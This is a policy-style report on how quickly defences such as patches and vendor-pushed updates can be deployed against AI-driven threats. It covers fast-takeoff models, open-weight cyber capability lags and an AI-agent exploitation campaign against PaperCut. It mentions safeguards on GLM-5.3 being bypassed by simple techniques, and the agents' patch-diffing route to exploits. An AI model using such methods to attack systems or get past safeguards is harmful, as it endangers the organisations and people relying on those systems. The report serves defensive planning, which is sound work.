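# Which defensive measures can be deployed in weeks and which take years

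## What a fast takeoff is and how much warning it might leave

Defences against a dangerous AI system vary widely in how long they take to put in place. A browser maker can send a fix to a great many machines within days, while an electricity company that orders a large power transformer may wait years for it. Changing settings, replacing devices, training staff and passing new laws mostly fall in between. Whether a defence arrives in time also depends on how quickly AI systems become dangerous and how early people with authority notice.

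In the AI literature, "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems. In this report, a fast takeoff is one that takes weeks or months because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the lines differently, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). He called a takeoff slow if it took decades to centuries, moderate if it took months to years, and fast if it took minutes to days. A three-month takeoff is fast by this report's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

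### Who expects a fast takeoff, and on what grounds

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965: designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a still better machine, and so on. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how economists and forecasters have since turned this into equations. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems. The usual starting point is

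dA/dt = k·A^r

where k is a constant. If r equals 1, capability grows exponentially, at a steady percentage rate. If r is greater than 1, the percentage rate itself keeps climbing, and the curve heads for a vertical line at a finite date.

Recent models get their value of r from the economics of research. In a standard version,

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The parameter λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β allows for new ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model is slower than exponential. Once AI does the research, labour becomes the product of computing power C and the efficiency A with which AI uses it. Replacing L with C·A gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β. On these assumptions, progress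 can explode even with a fixed stock of chips.

Ord doubts that growth would approach a vertical line. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but each trip round the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. Designing better pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. Growth can approach a vertical line only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and he thinks it is likely to have a minimum. He sketches a path in which progress speeds up as AI replaces human researchers, then continues at a much faster but steady exponential rate, then levels off. Even if he is right, a defender with only a few months to act is little better off.

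A more direct objection is that AI researchers would run short of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the sceptics' case that research labour and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. Ideas eventually have to be tested, and tests use computing power. If the sceptics are right, the derivation above, which holds C fixed while A rises sharply, gives the wrong answer, because a vast population of AI researchers would have to share the same machines.

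The widest public disagreement is over how much any of this would matter outside the laboratories. In a mid-2025 reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that it expected a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI changes the world only as fast as institutions adopt it, which is slow in high-stakes settings. Self-driving cars, for example, took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could scale up each round of testing. They also expect AI's share of AI research to rise gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that growth would be continuous but argues that it could still be very fast. It also argues that the boldest users set the pace, and that AI laboratories,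 which face little regulation, can immediately use each new model to help develop the next.

For anyone planning defences, the reply about laboratories matters most. Hospitals and courts may well adopt AI slowly, but that would not slow a system that is improving inside a company, and criminals are not bound by the same caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also describes how the acceleration could happen inside laboratories, too fast for outsiders to follow, even while the wider economy changes slowly. The review also describes a model in which the two camps come closer together, because AI has already transformed much of the world by the time it reaches full human level. In that case there would be many early signs of danger, though people would still have to believe them.

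### When danger exists and when people accept it

Governments and companies act on a dangerous capability only once they accept that it exists, which is usually some time after a system first has it. The warning window is the time between the first widely accepted sign of danger and the moment a defence is needed, so each week of disbelief shortens it by a week. If a capability appears on day 0, decision makers accept it on day 90 and attackers use it on day 150, defenders have 60 days.

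AI-assisted hacking in 2026 illustrates the lag. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Specialists reacted quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reports that AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began and that international warnings followed. Wider acceptance took until the autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that the risks started to materialise in late October, when a flood of critical software flaws came to light and people began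 to speak of "Black October". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the world had reached a tipping point. He was talking about AI in general rather than hacking, so the seven months from April to November are only an illustration of the lag, not a measurement.

Specialist testers can also fall behind. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest test of hacking ability, and an OpenAI model solved it the first time the institute used it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress had caught AISI off guard. One of the two successful models, GPT-6 Astra, had begun to reach customers in September, but AISI did not publish the result until 1 December. The result proves less than the headlines suggested. Help Net Security's *AI models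 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were on watch, and that a router fault gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Still, if a takeoff lasted three months, a test that took five months to build would not be ready until after it was over, unless work on the test had started beforehand.

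Ord shows that in his more general models, no set of measurements over a finite period can confirm or rule out that an explosion is under way, because the answer depends on how the process behaves later. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% fits both a curve that becomes vertical and one that never does. He suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, so that outsiders would at least know how fast the feedback loop is running.

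Even after people accept a warning, they need time to decide what to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. It includes a thought experiment in which the events of the twentieth century happen ten times faster, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thought and institutional schedules do not speed up with the technology, and the paper concludes that some preparation, such as reforming slow institutions, is feasible only beforehand.

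None of these models gives a warning time that planners could rely on, so the rest of this report compares defences against three assumed windows of three weeks, six months and three years. These are assumptions, not forecasts, and imply nothing about which is most likely. Three weeks represents a rapid rise in AI capability inside one laboratory that outsiders recognise late. Six months is roughly how long advanced hacking ability has recently taken to spread from the best commercial models to freely downloadable ones. Three years fits the gradual view, in which AI visibly changes the world before it becomes overwhelming.

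### Hardening, and how it differs from safeguards on the AI

Hardening means making systems, infrastructure and institutions harder to attack. Unlike safeguards on the AI itself, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its inputs and outputs, hardening works the same way whichever model an attacker has. This matters because safeguards fail. In Anthropic's simulated tests of GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A commentary in Lawfare even calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on tightening cybersecurity.

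In practice much hardening is mundane. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take services off the internet if they have no need to be there, keep tested backups, disconnect old systems that nobody can monitor or repair, and deal with software flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new advice. The items also move at very different speeds. An administrator can close an internet connection in minutes, while a factory that depends on an old control system may need years to replace it. (Whether any hardening could matter against a vastly more capable system is a separate dispute, and it turns on start dates.)

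*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful way to classify such measures by where they act in a chain of harm: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and limits on what developers build or release act on the first two links. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the rest by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the first harm, or remedying the damage afterwards. For a terrorist group that might use AI to attack a power grid, avoidance might mean international agreements that make prosecution more likely, defence might mean AI tools that find and fix flaws in the grid's computers, and remedy might mean backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the network. Hardening is mostly defence, though backups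 and drills are partly remedy. The paper illustrates these categories but doesn't rank the measures or estimate how long they take, so it doesn't show whether a measure could act soon enough.

### The vocabulary of software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is working code, or a method, that uses it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes skill, and researchers measure that skill separately. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, tracks how far an AI model gets towards a working attack on 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. It protects only the machines that have received it, and its coverage is the share of exposed machines protected at a given date.

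A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has a patch, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Most flaws never lead to a known attack, so defenders need to know which ones to fix first. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to deal with them.

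All this is hardest to apply to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and refrigeration. The operator of a water pump may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a patch, whereas an office laptop can restart overnight.

### The second clock

Besides the warning window, defenders have a second limited period, which starts when a leading company builds a model with a dangerous capability and ends when anyone can download a model that has it. Open-weight models have public parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour. Their developers cannot monitor or ban users, or take the model back.

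In July 2026, AISI measured this gap for hacking by matching open-weight models with earlier closed models that scored about the same and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and warns that the figure does not predict when open models will match the jump Mythos Preview made in April.

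Later estimates of the gap are similar but depend on the test. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in the comparison. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, places the same model a little further behind. The gap looks larger on exploit development alone. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on ExploitBench. By contrast, two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones in a security vendor's test, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* lists no Anthropic model among the five.

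The lag could also lengthen. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes Tencent and Moonshot reducing the hacking ability of new models, and Alibaba withholding the weights of its latest one, after the Chinese government proposed to restrict exports of such technology. These steps do not remove models already in circulation.

This second clock starts at the capability date, whether or not anyone has accepted the danger. If acceptance takes three months, a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves one to four months for action. Anthropic tried to use the whole interval by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with it. Each flaw then needed a patch, which had to reach the machines that run the software.

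## How availability, deployment and coverage measure defensive speed

Attackers can use a flaw both while its maker writes the patch and while owners install it, so a single figure for how long the fix took doesn't show how long each stage lasted. Three measures separate these delays: availability, deployment and coverage.

Time to availability runs from when defenders learn of a weakness to when they have a usable defence against it. Time to deployment runs from when the defence becomes usable to when it is in place on a given system. Coverage is the share of the exposed population that the defence protects on a stated date.

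A defence can be fast on one measure and slow on another. Suppose a cloud company takes four months to fix a flaw in its own service, then updates all its servers in an afternoon. Availability is slow, but deployment is fast and coverage reaches 100% the same day. Patches for programs on office computers are often available quickly but slow to reach every machine. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of AI and software flaws, that such a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. An administrator who installs a patch within the hour has deployed it quickly, but coverage stays low if most other machines remain unpatched.

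Time to availability and time to deployment both leave out the period before defenders knew of the weakness. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a study by Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, gives the example of a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR. Attackers had working exploits 110 days before the flaw became public, and time to availability counts none of those days. The average organisation then took 137 days to fix the flaw, for a total exposure of 247 days, and about 15% of vulnerable systems still lacked the fix a year after disclosure.

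### A formula for coverage

A simple model of how coverage grows is

C(t) = M × (1 − 2^(−(t − a)/h))

Here t is the number of days since defenders learned of the weakness, and a is the day the defence becomes available, before which coverage is zero. M is the share of the population that will ever install the defence. The half-life h is the time it takes half of the remaining eventual installers to act. M is usually below 1 because some machines have no attentive owner, run software that its maker has abandoned, or control something that people are afraid to switch off.

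Suppose a patch arrives on day 7, 80% of owners will eventually install it, and installation has a half-life of 30 days. By day 28 the patch has been out for 21 days, or 0.7 half-lives. About 38% of the eventual installers have acted, so coverage is 0.8 × 0.38, or about 31%. By day 187, six half-lives have passed, 98% of the eventual installers have acted, and coverage is 79%. For the three warning windows assumed earlier, the patch protects 22% of machines after three weeks (day 21), 79% after six months and 80% after three years.

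Changing one number at a time shows where effort pays off:

| Change to the example | Coverage on day 28 | Coverage on day 187 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 79% |
| Patch ready on day 0 | 38% | 79% |
| Half-life of 15 days | 50% | 80% |
| Every owner installs eventually | 38% | 98% |

If the window is a few weeks, halving the half-life helps most. Over six months, speed hardly matters, and nearly all the gain comes from reaching owners who would otherwise never install the patch.

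In practice, installation slows down more than the formula allows. Qualys tracked flaws from the day the US cybersecurity agency CISA added them to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, counting each flaw on each machine separately. In the year to October 2025, 68% of these cases were still open after 7 days, 35% after 28 days, 21% after 91 days and 9% after 364 days. Assuming the last 9% are never fixed, the half-life of the rest rose from about 18 days between day 7 and day 28 to about 54 days between day 28 and day 91. Owners presumably fix the easy machines first. Estimates based on the first month's half-life will therefore overstate how quickly flaws are fixed over the following five months.

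### What a median repair time leaves out

Companies usually report their speed as a median repair time, which normally covers only completed repairs. In the formula, that median is exactly h days after the patch is released, whatever the value of M, the share of machines that eventually get the patch. If h is 30 days and M falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the median stays at 30 days while the share of machines that never get the patch triples from 20% to 60%.

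The median repair time for the same rollout also depends on the date of the count and on whether it includes machines that are never repaired. In the example, 60% of machines have been repaired by day 67, and their median repair time is about 20 days after the patch came out. Once the rollout finishes, the median for repaired machines is 30 days. Including the machines that are never repaired raises it to 42 days, the point at which half of all machines have the patch.

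Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) measures both the share of vulnerabilities that organisations fix and the median time they take. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop, the data covered more than 13,000 organisations, and the time was counted from when the organisation detected the flaw.

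Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, so the median flaw was not fully fixed. The 43-day median must therefore come either from completed repairs alone or from a statistical method that projects the unfinished ones forward. If it comes from completed repairs, which is the simpler reading, organisations had fully fixed only about 13% of the flaws, half of the 26%, within 43 days of detecting them. Treating 43 days as the typical wait would badly overestimate coverage.

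Verizon's median moved in the right direction, but Qualys's median time from detection to repair was nine days in both years, and its average fell from 32 days to under 24. Over the same period, the share of cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%, and the share that owners had closed by the end of the observation period fell from 96% to 91%. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) explains that the steady median is easy to misread because security teams handled each flaw they reached about as quickly as before, but reached a smaller share of the flaws.

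A growing workload probably explains why the share of flaws fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Qualys counted 527 million cases in the latest year, up from 296 million the year before. Verizon found that the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to deal with. CyberScoop gives the earlier number as 11, so the new one is 16 or 17. Both 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 or 17 come to roughly four, so the typical organisation may have fixed the same number of flaws in both years while the total grew. The formula misses this effect because it treats each patch separately. When patches arrive faster than staff can install them, every patch has a lower M, a longer h, or both.

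### Nine days, 43 days and 87 days

Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a third, longer median time to patch. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 days for flaws with no known attacks. This median and the previous two measure different things.

| Median | Clock starts | Clock stops | Population |
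|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (Qualys) | A scanner first detects the flaw on a machine | The owner fixes that machine | Completed repairs of known exploited flaws, year to October 2025 |
| 43 days (Verizon) | The organisation detects the flaw | The organisation has fully fixed it | Known exploited flaws at more than 13,000 organisations, 2025 |
| 87 days (Moody's) | The flaw becomes public | Organisations patch it | Known exploited flaws that became public in the two years to about February 2026 |

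The unit of counting explains most of the difference between Qualys and Verizon. Imagine a company with 1,000 laptops that fixes a flaw on 900 of them within nine days and never gets to the other 100. Qualys's method records 900 quick repairs and 100 open cases. Verizon's records one flaw that the company has not fully fixed. Closure rates of 91% and 26% can therefore both be right, even though the two studies share data. (They do not share all of it, since the security company Tenable also supplied repair records to Verizon.)

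Moody's starts counting earlier, at publication, so its figure includes the time before an organisation's scanner finds the flaw. Poireault also interprets the 87 days to mean that half of the exploited flaws remain unpatched after three months. If he is right, the median includes unfixed flaws, as a coverage measure should. The gap between 87 and 107 days suggests that owners patch only about three weeks sooner when there is evidence of real attacks.

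None of the three studies is current. Verizon's data end in November 2025 and Moody's used figures from February 2026, both before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records, the entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Moody's warned that repair times may have changed since its study. More work for the same staff would probably have made them longer, but the studies cannot show that.

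In each of the four years of Qualys data, between 58% and 63% of cases were still open a week after detection, despite new tools and tighter rules. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) relays Verizon's suggestion that this may be a "speed of light" for repairs that depend on human approval and scheduled maintenance. Qualys sells automated repair, so it has an interest in presenting this as a limit that only automation can break. Its own data also show that some owners fixed about 64 million cases, roughly 12% of the total, before CISA had listed the flaw. The steady first-week figure is good evidence of how most organisations work today, but weak evidence that they could not work faster in an emergency.

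### How quickly attackers move

Lbath and colleagues measured the attackers' speed by counting the days from a flaw's CVE record to its entry in CISA's catalogue, which lists only flaws with reliable evidence of an attack. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, the median was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of entries appeared on or before the day of the CVE record. They found no trend over those years.

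Mandiant, Google's security-investigation business, reports a much steeper fall in the time between patch and attack. In 2018 and 2019, the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the average was 5 days, and Mandiant estimates that in 2025 the first known attack came an average of 7 days before the patch.

Much of the conflict comes from comparing averages with medians. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others 2, 3, 5 and 15 days after theirs. The average is minus 7 days, although four of the five attacks followed the patch and the median is 3 days. Real data contain such extremes. Besides the WinRAR flaw, Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers were using 182 days before it became public. The studies also measure from different events. Lbath and colleagues leave out flaws that CISA took more than 90 days to list,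 which shortens their median, but CISA lists flaws after they are attacked, which lengthens it.

Attack times also have a selection problem, because they cover only flaws that somebody attacked. Qualys estimates that fewer than 1% of publicly disclosed flaws are confirmed, remotely exploitable and in use by attackers. A median of 2 to 5 days measures how fast attackers move on the flaws they choose to exploit. A defender who could predict which flaws those would be could safely leave most patches until later.

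Lbath and colleagues found no clear acceleration in the public record by mid-July 2026, although AI ought to be shortening these times. Published exploit code was appearing slightly later in 2026 than in earlier years. In tests, however, Mythos Preview has written attacks on web browsers within hours of a public patch, and GLM-5.3 has developed attacks on six Firefox releases from the information that was public on release day. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations, that defenders have absorbed the extra flaws without slowing down or that attackers are not yet using AI at scale, and say they cannot tell from the records which is right.

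### The PaperCut campaign

A few weeks after that data ended, one attacker did use AI at scale. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to observe attackers, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute. The target was PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage and charge for printing. Its maker published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. On 31 August, at 14:44 UTC, the attacker downloaded the advisory and the versions of PaperCut from before and after the patch. The attacker's AI agents, which ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's Codex software, compared the two versions to find what had changed, wrote exploits, and practised on a private test network. They broke into a real server in Australia at 18:39, just under four hours after the download.

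The main wave began at 08:30 the next morning. The agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

A corrected version of PaperCut was available before the attack, so the problem was deployment. If the patch came out with the advisory, and installation followed the half-life and M from the earlier example, about 7% of servers would have had it at the first break-in and 10% by the end of the campaign. Cutting the half-life to 15 days would have raised the second figure only to about 19%. Even a very good ordinary patching process leaves most machines exposed when defenders have four to six days to act.

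The four-hour figure covers one attacker and one program, and it runs from the start of the attacker's work, four days after the advisory came out. *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window*, Eurasia Review's analysis of the case, cautions that the campaign did not show that attackers exploit every new flaw this quickly.

Other defences limited the damage, though it is hard to say by how much. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, but GreyNoise notes that the attacker had not followed up at every victim, so some of the others may have been lucky. Where the attacker continued, gaining full control took between 5 and 144 minutes. One route to full control used a pair of Windows flaws whose register numbers date from 2021, which some victims had still not patched. In at least one case, a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests before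 they reach a server, stopped the attack. Such filters have their own coverage curve, and an owner can often install one without waiting for the patch.

### How much coverage is enough

Even high patch coverage may do little to protect the edge of an organisation's network, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a company has 50 machines open to the internet and each has an independent 95% chance of having the patch. The chance that all 50 have it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. That chance rises to about 60% if each machine's chance is 99%, and to about 95% if it is 99.9%. Verizon's strict measure, the share of flaws that an organisation has fixed completely, suits this case better than Qualys's count of machines.

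Independence is also a generous assumption. Sistany argues that the flaws software makers leave unfixed are not a random sample. Makers tend to fix the easy flaws and postpone those deep in a product's design, which are often the most useful to an attacker. He admits exceptions, such as flaws in code that reads files from strangers, which can be easy to fix and very valuable to attack. The machines left uncovered are probably not a random sample either. Qualys's reasons for cases that stay open all year include old system designs, unclear ownership and systems too critical to interrupt, and critical systems are attractive targets. Covering 90% of machines may therefore remove much less than 90% of the danger.

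Partial coverage does more good against a threat that spreads from machine to machine, such as a worm. In the standard epidemic model, each infected machine infects R others when none has protection. Coverage C cuts this number to R × (1 − C). The outbreak shrinks once the number falls below 1, which happens when C exceeds 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, coverage must pass 67%, which the example patch does around day 85. If R is 10, coverage must pass 90%, which the example patch never does because M is only 80%. Coverage below the threshold still slows the spread. On day 28, with 31% of machines protected, a worm with an R of 3 infects about two others per machine. The model assumes that machines meet at random and that the patch always works, so these thresholds are approximate.

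In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker used two servers to work through lists of targets on the internet, rather than spreading from victim to victim like a worm. A patched server at one school therefore gave no protection to an unpatched one at another. Coverage of 50% would have roughly halved the number of victims without slowing the attack on the rest. If AI agents can find and attack each target directly, defenders cannot count on the indirect protection that vaccination gives to unvaccinated people.

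Average coverage is almost useless as a measure of defense when the whole network depends on one component. In many office networks, a machine called a domain controller controls who can log in to all the others. Some PaperCut victims had installed the print software on that machine, so the break-in gave the attacker the whole network at once. Patching 99% of the computers but missing this one leaves the network open, while patching or isolating it on the first day provides most of the protection, even if the rest wait for months.

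For a component like this, the useful measure is the time to deployment on one named system. Eurasia Review recommends counting from the first warning that defenders can act on until they have verified that a protective measure works. It argues that a quarterly report of patches eventually installed does not show how long attackers could reach an essential service. An owner can make that interval very short, because the half-life measured across a whole population does not limit a single machine with someone standing by. The owner needs to know beforehand which machine it is and who has the authority to take it offline.

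## Software updates installed remotely by the vendor

PaperCut's maker had published a corrected version before the attack began, but someone at each organisation still had to install it. In a central push, the vendor installs the update remotely on many machines, with no action by their owners. Browsers such as Chrome work this way, and so do most phones and home computers whose owners leave automatic updates on. Some products download updates automatically but need permission to install them, so the fix still depends on someone approving it.

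In the coverage formula, an update installed remotely by the vendor shortens the half-life and raises M, because it reaches owners who would never have looked for a patch.

### From a finished fix to an updated machine

Once programmers have written a fix, the vendor builds it by turning the source code into the files that machines run. Testers try those files on a range of systems. The vendor then signs them with a secret cryptographic key, so that each machine can check that the files came from the vendor and that nobody altered them on the way. In a staged release, the vendor sends the update to a small group of machines first and widens the group in steps, called rings, as long as nothing breaks. Each machine downloads the update and usually has to restart the program or the whole device before the old code stops running. Finally, the vendor checks how many machines report the new version.

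| Step | Who can delay or stop the update |
|---|---|
| Build, test, sign | The vendor |
| Staged release | The vendor, company administrators who hold new versions back, and on some phones the manufacturer or the mobile carrier |
| Download | Administrators and device owners who turn automatic updates off |
| Restart | Administrators and device owners |
| Check | Nobody, but the vendor sees only the machines that report back |

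Apple's fast channel for urgent fixes, Background Security Improvements, shows how much the later steps matter. It repairs exposed parts of the system, such as the WebKit browser engine, without a full operating-system update. TidBITS's *Apple Relaunches Background Security Improvements with WebKit Patch* (2026) says the first fix, released on 17 March, should install itself only if the owner has left a particular setting on. The fix was available only for the latest system versions, which TidBITS thought few people had, because Apple had released them mainly to support a new monitor and a new laptop. AppleInsider's *Apple's latest Background Security Improvement targets a WebKit flaw* adds that owners can remove such a fix later. In August 2026, Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* still listed only that one release, so nobody yet knows how the channel would perform in an emergency.

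Google has released weekly security updates for Chrome since 2023, as Mason and Ravichandran (2026) explain in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, and in September 2026 it moved from a new version every four weeks to one every two. Much of Chrome's source code is public, so an attacker can study a fix before users receive it. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) say in *Fresher features, faster fixes* that shorter cycles reduce the time attackers have to do this and make it easier to handle the growing number of fixes that AI tools generate. Companies can opt out of the faster pace by staying on a channel that moves to a new version only every eight weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Google speeds up Chrome updates with new security-focused release cycle*.

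On Android phones, most of the delay can come before the vendor starts sending the update. Android's kernel, the core of the operating system, derives from Linux, whose fixes appear in public. These fixes pass into Google's own versions of the kernel and then into the software for each phone. Shehada and Qian (2026) traced a set of fixes along this route in *Aftershock*. The median delay before a fix reached Google's kernel versions was 21.5 days for versions that had received it, but at least 71.4 days when versions still waiting were included. Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, based on only eight completed cases. Google maintains Android and makes the Pixel, so these delays occurred without a separate manufacturer. Sending the update quickly after such delays saves a few weeks at most.

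### How quickly pushed updates arrive

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) is the most detailed comparison of pushed and manual updates, though it is now dated. It followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs over five years, using records from a total of 8.4 million computers. Silent updates, which need nothing from the user, reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, against 41 days for manual updates. If every machine eventually updated, those half-lives would give 42% coverage after three weeks with silent updates and 30% without. The study compared program versions that updated silently with versions that did not, so other changes between versions may explain part of the difference.

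Even Chrome, the fastest program in the study to reach half of its machines, took 246 days to reach 90%. An earlier study had found 97% of Chrome browsers up to date within 21 days. The earlier researchers counted browsers that were contacting Google's servers, whereas Nappa and colleagues also counted copies that people had installed but rarely opened. Even a browser that nobody opens can be a risk, because Nappa and colleagues built two attacks that made a computer run a forgotten, outdated copy of a program.

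The fastest figure in their review comes from a much older study of 300 million Windows Update users, in which 80% received a patch within 24 hours. The same difference in population helps explain this speed, because the study covered computers already connected to the update service and left out those whose owners had switched off automatic updating. The figure gives a reasonable idea of how fast a vendor can push an update when nothing blocks it.

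Apple publishes the clearest recent figures for phones. It released iOS 26, a major new version of the iPhone operating system, on 15 September 2025. After 150 days, 66% of all iPhones were running it, as were 74% of those introduced in the previous four years, according to 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). By 7 June 2026, after 265 days, those shares had risen to 79% and 86%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). Another 14% of all iPhones were running the previous version, iOS 18, and 7% were running something older, according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall* (2026). Apple counted only phones that used its App Store on the day in question, so the figures exclude phones that were not in use.

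These shares measure the adoption of a new system with new features, which some people avoid for reasons unrelated to security, so they probably understate how quickly iPhones would take a small urgent fix. But if Apple sends urgent fixes only to the newest version, its fast channel can't reach a larger share of iPhones than these figures show. Outside estimates are less reliable. heise online's *Apple provides initial figures for iOS 26* (2026) describes the confusion caused by faulty numbers from the web-traffic firm StatCounter before Apple published its own.

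Recent evidence for browsers and desktop computers is weaker. In September, Google announced how often it ships Chrome, but not what share of users have each version. For company computers, the nearest current measure is from Qualys, which found that 35% of cases of known exploited flaws were still open after 28 days. That figure combines pushed updates with those that staff install by hand.

### Machines that a push never reaches

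Some machines run software that its maker no longer supports, so there is no update to send. Markatos, Smaragdakis and colleagues examined 44.3 million computers reachable from the internet and found that more than 6 million, or about one in seven, were running at least one popular product past the end of its support. Some owners could move to a supported version, while others would have to replace their devices.

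On many servers, an administrator still has to install each new version by hand. One example is the security software that internet operators use to check whether another network is entitled to announce a block of addresses, as part of a system called RPKI. This software has no automatic updates, and *RPKI* (2024) reports that 41.2% of installations worldwide were open to at least one severe flaw that had been public for more than a year. Manual updates had therefore fully covered at most 59% of installations after a year.

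Factories, power stations and water plants sometimes deliberately keep their control systems off the internet to protect them from attackers. The vendor then can't install updates remotely, so staff have to carry them in by hand.

Software also contains components that other people wrote, often open-source libraries that a program's maker copied in and then forgot. An update can therefore install correctly and still deliver a vulnerable program. *An Empirical Study of JavaScript Inclusion Security Issues in Chrome Extensions* (Guan, 2025) found that 21.88% of the extensions it analysed, which are small add-ons for the Chrome browser, imported at least one library with a known vulnerability. Most extensions that used jQuery, a common library for web pages, had a version released more than 1,000 days before the extension's last update. Popular extensions with the most recent updates tended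 to contain older copies of jQuery, so a recent update date is weak evidence that the code inside is recent.

Two products that share a component can receive its fix at different times. Nappa and colleagues found 80 vulnerabilities in code that two programs shared, and the gap between the two patches was up to 118 days, with a median of 11. Attackers can use the first patch to look for the flaw in the program that is still unpatched.

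### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Its sensor, the part on each machine, runs partly inside the Windows kernel and starts early so that it can catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released small content files, which define the suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for, much more quickly. These files passed automatic checks, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers could not delay them by choosing an older version of the sensor.

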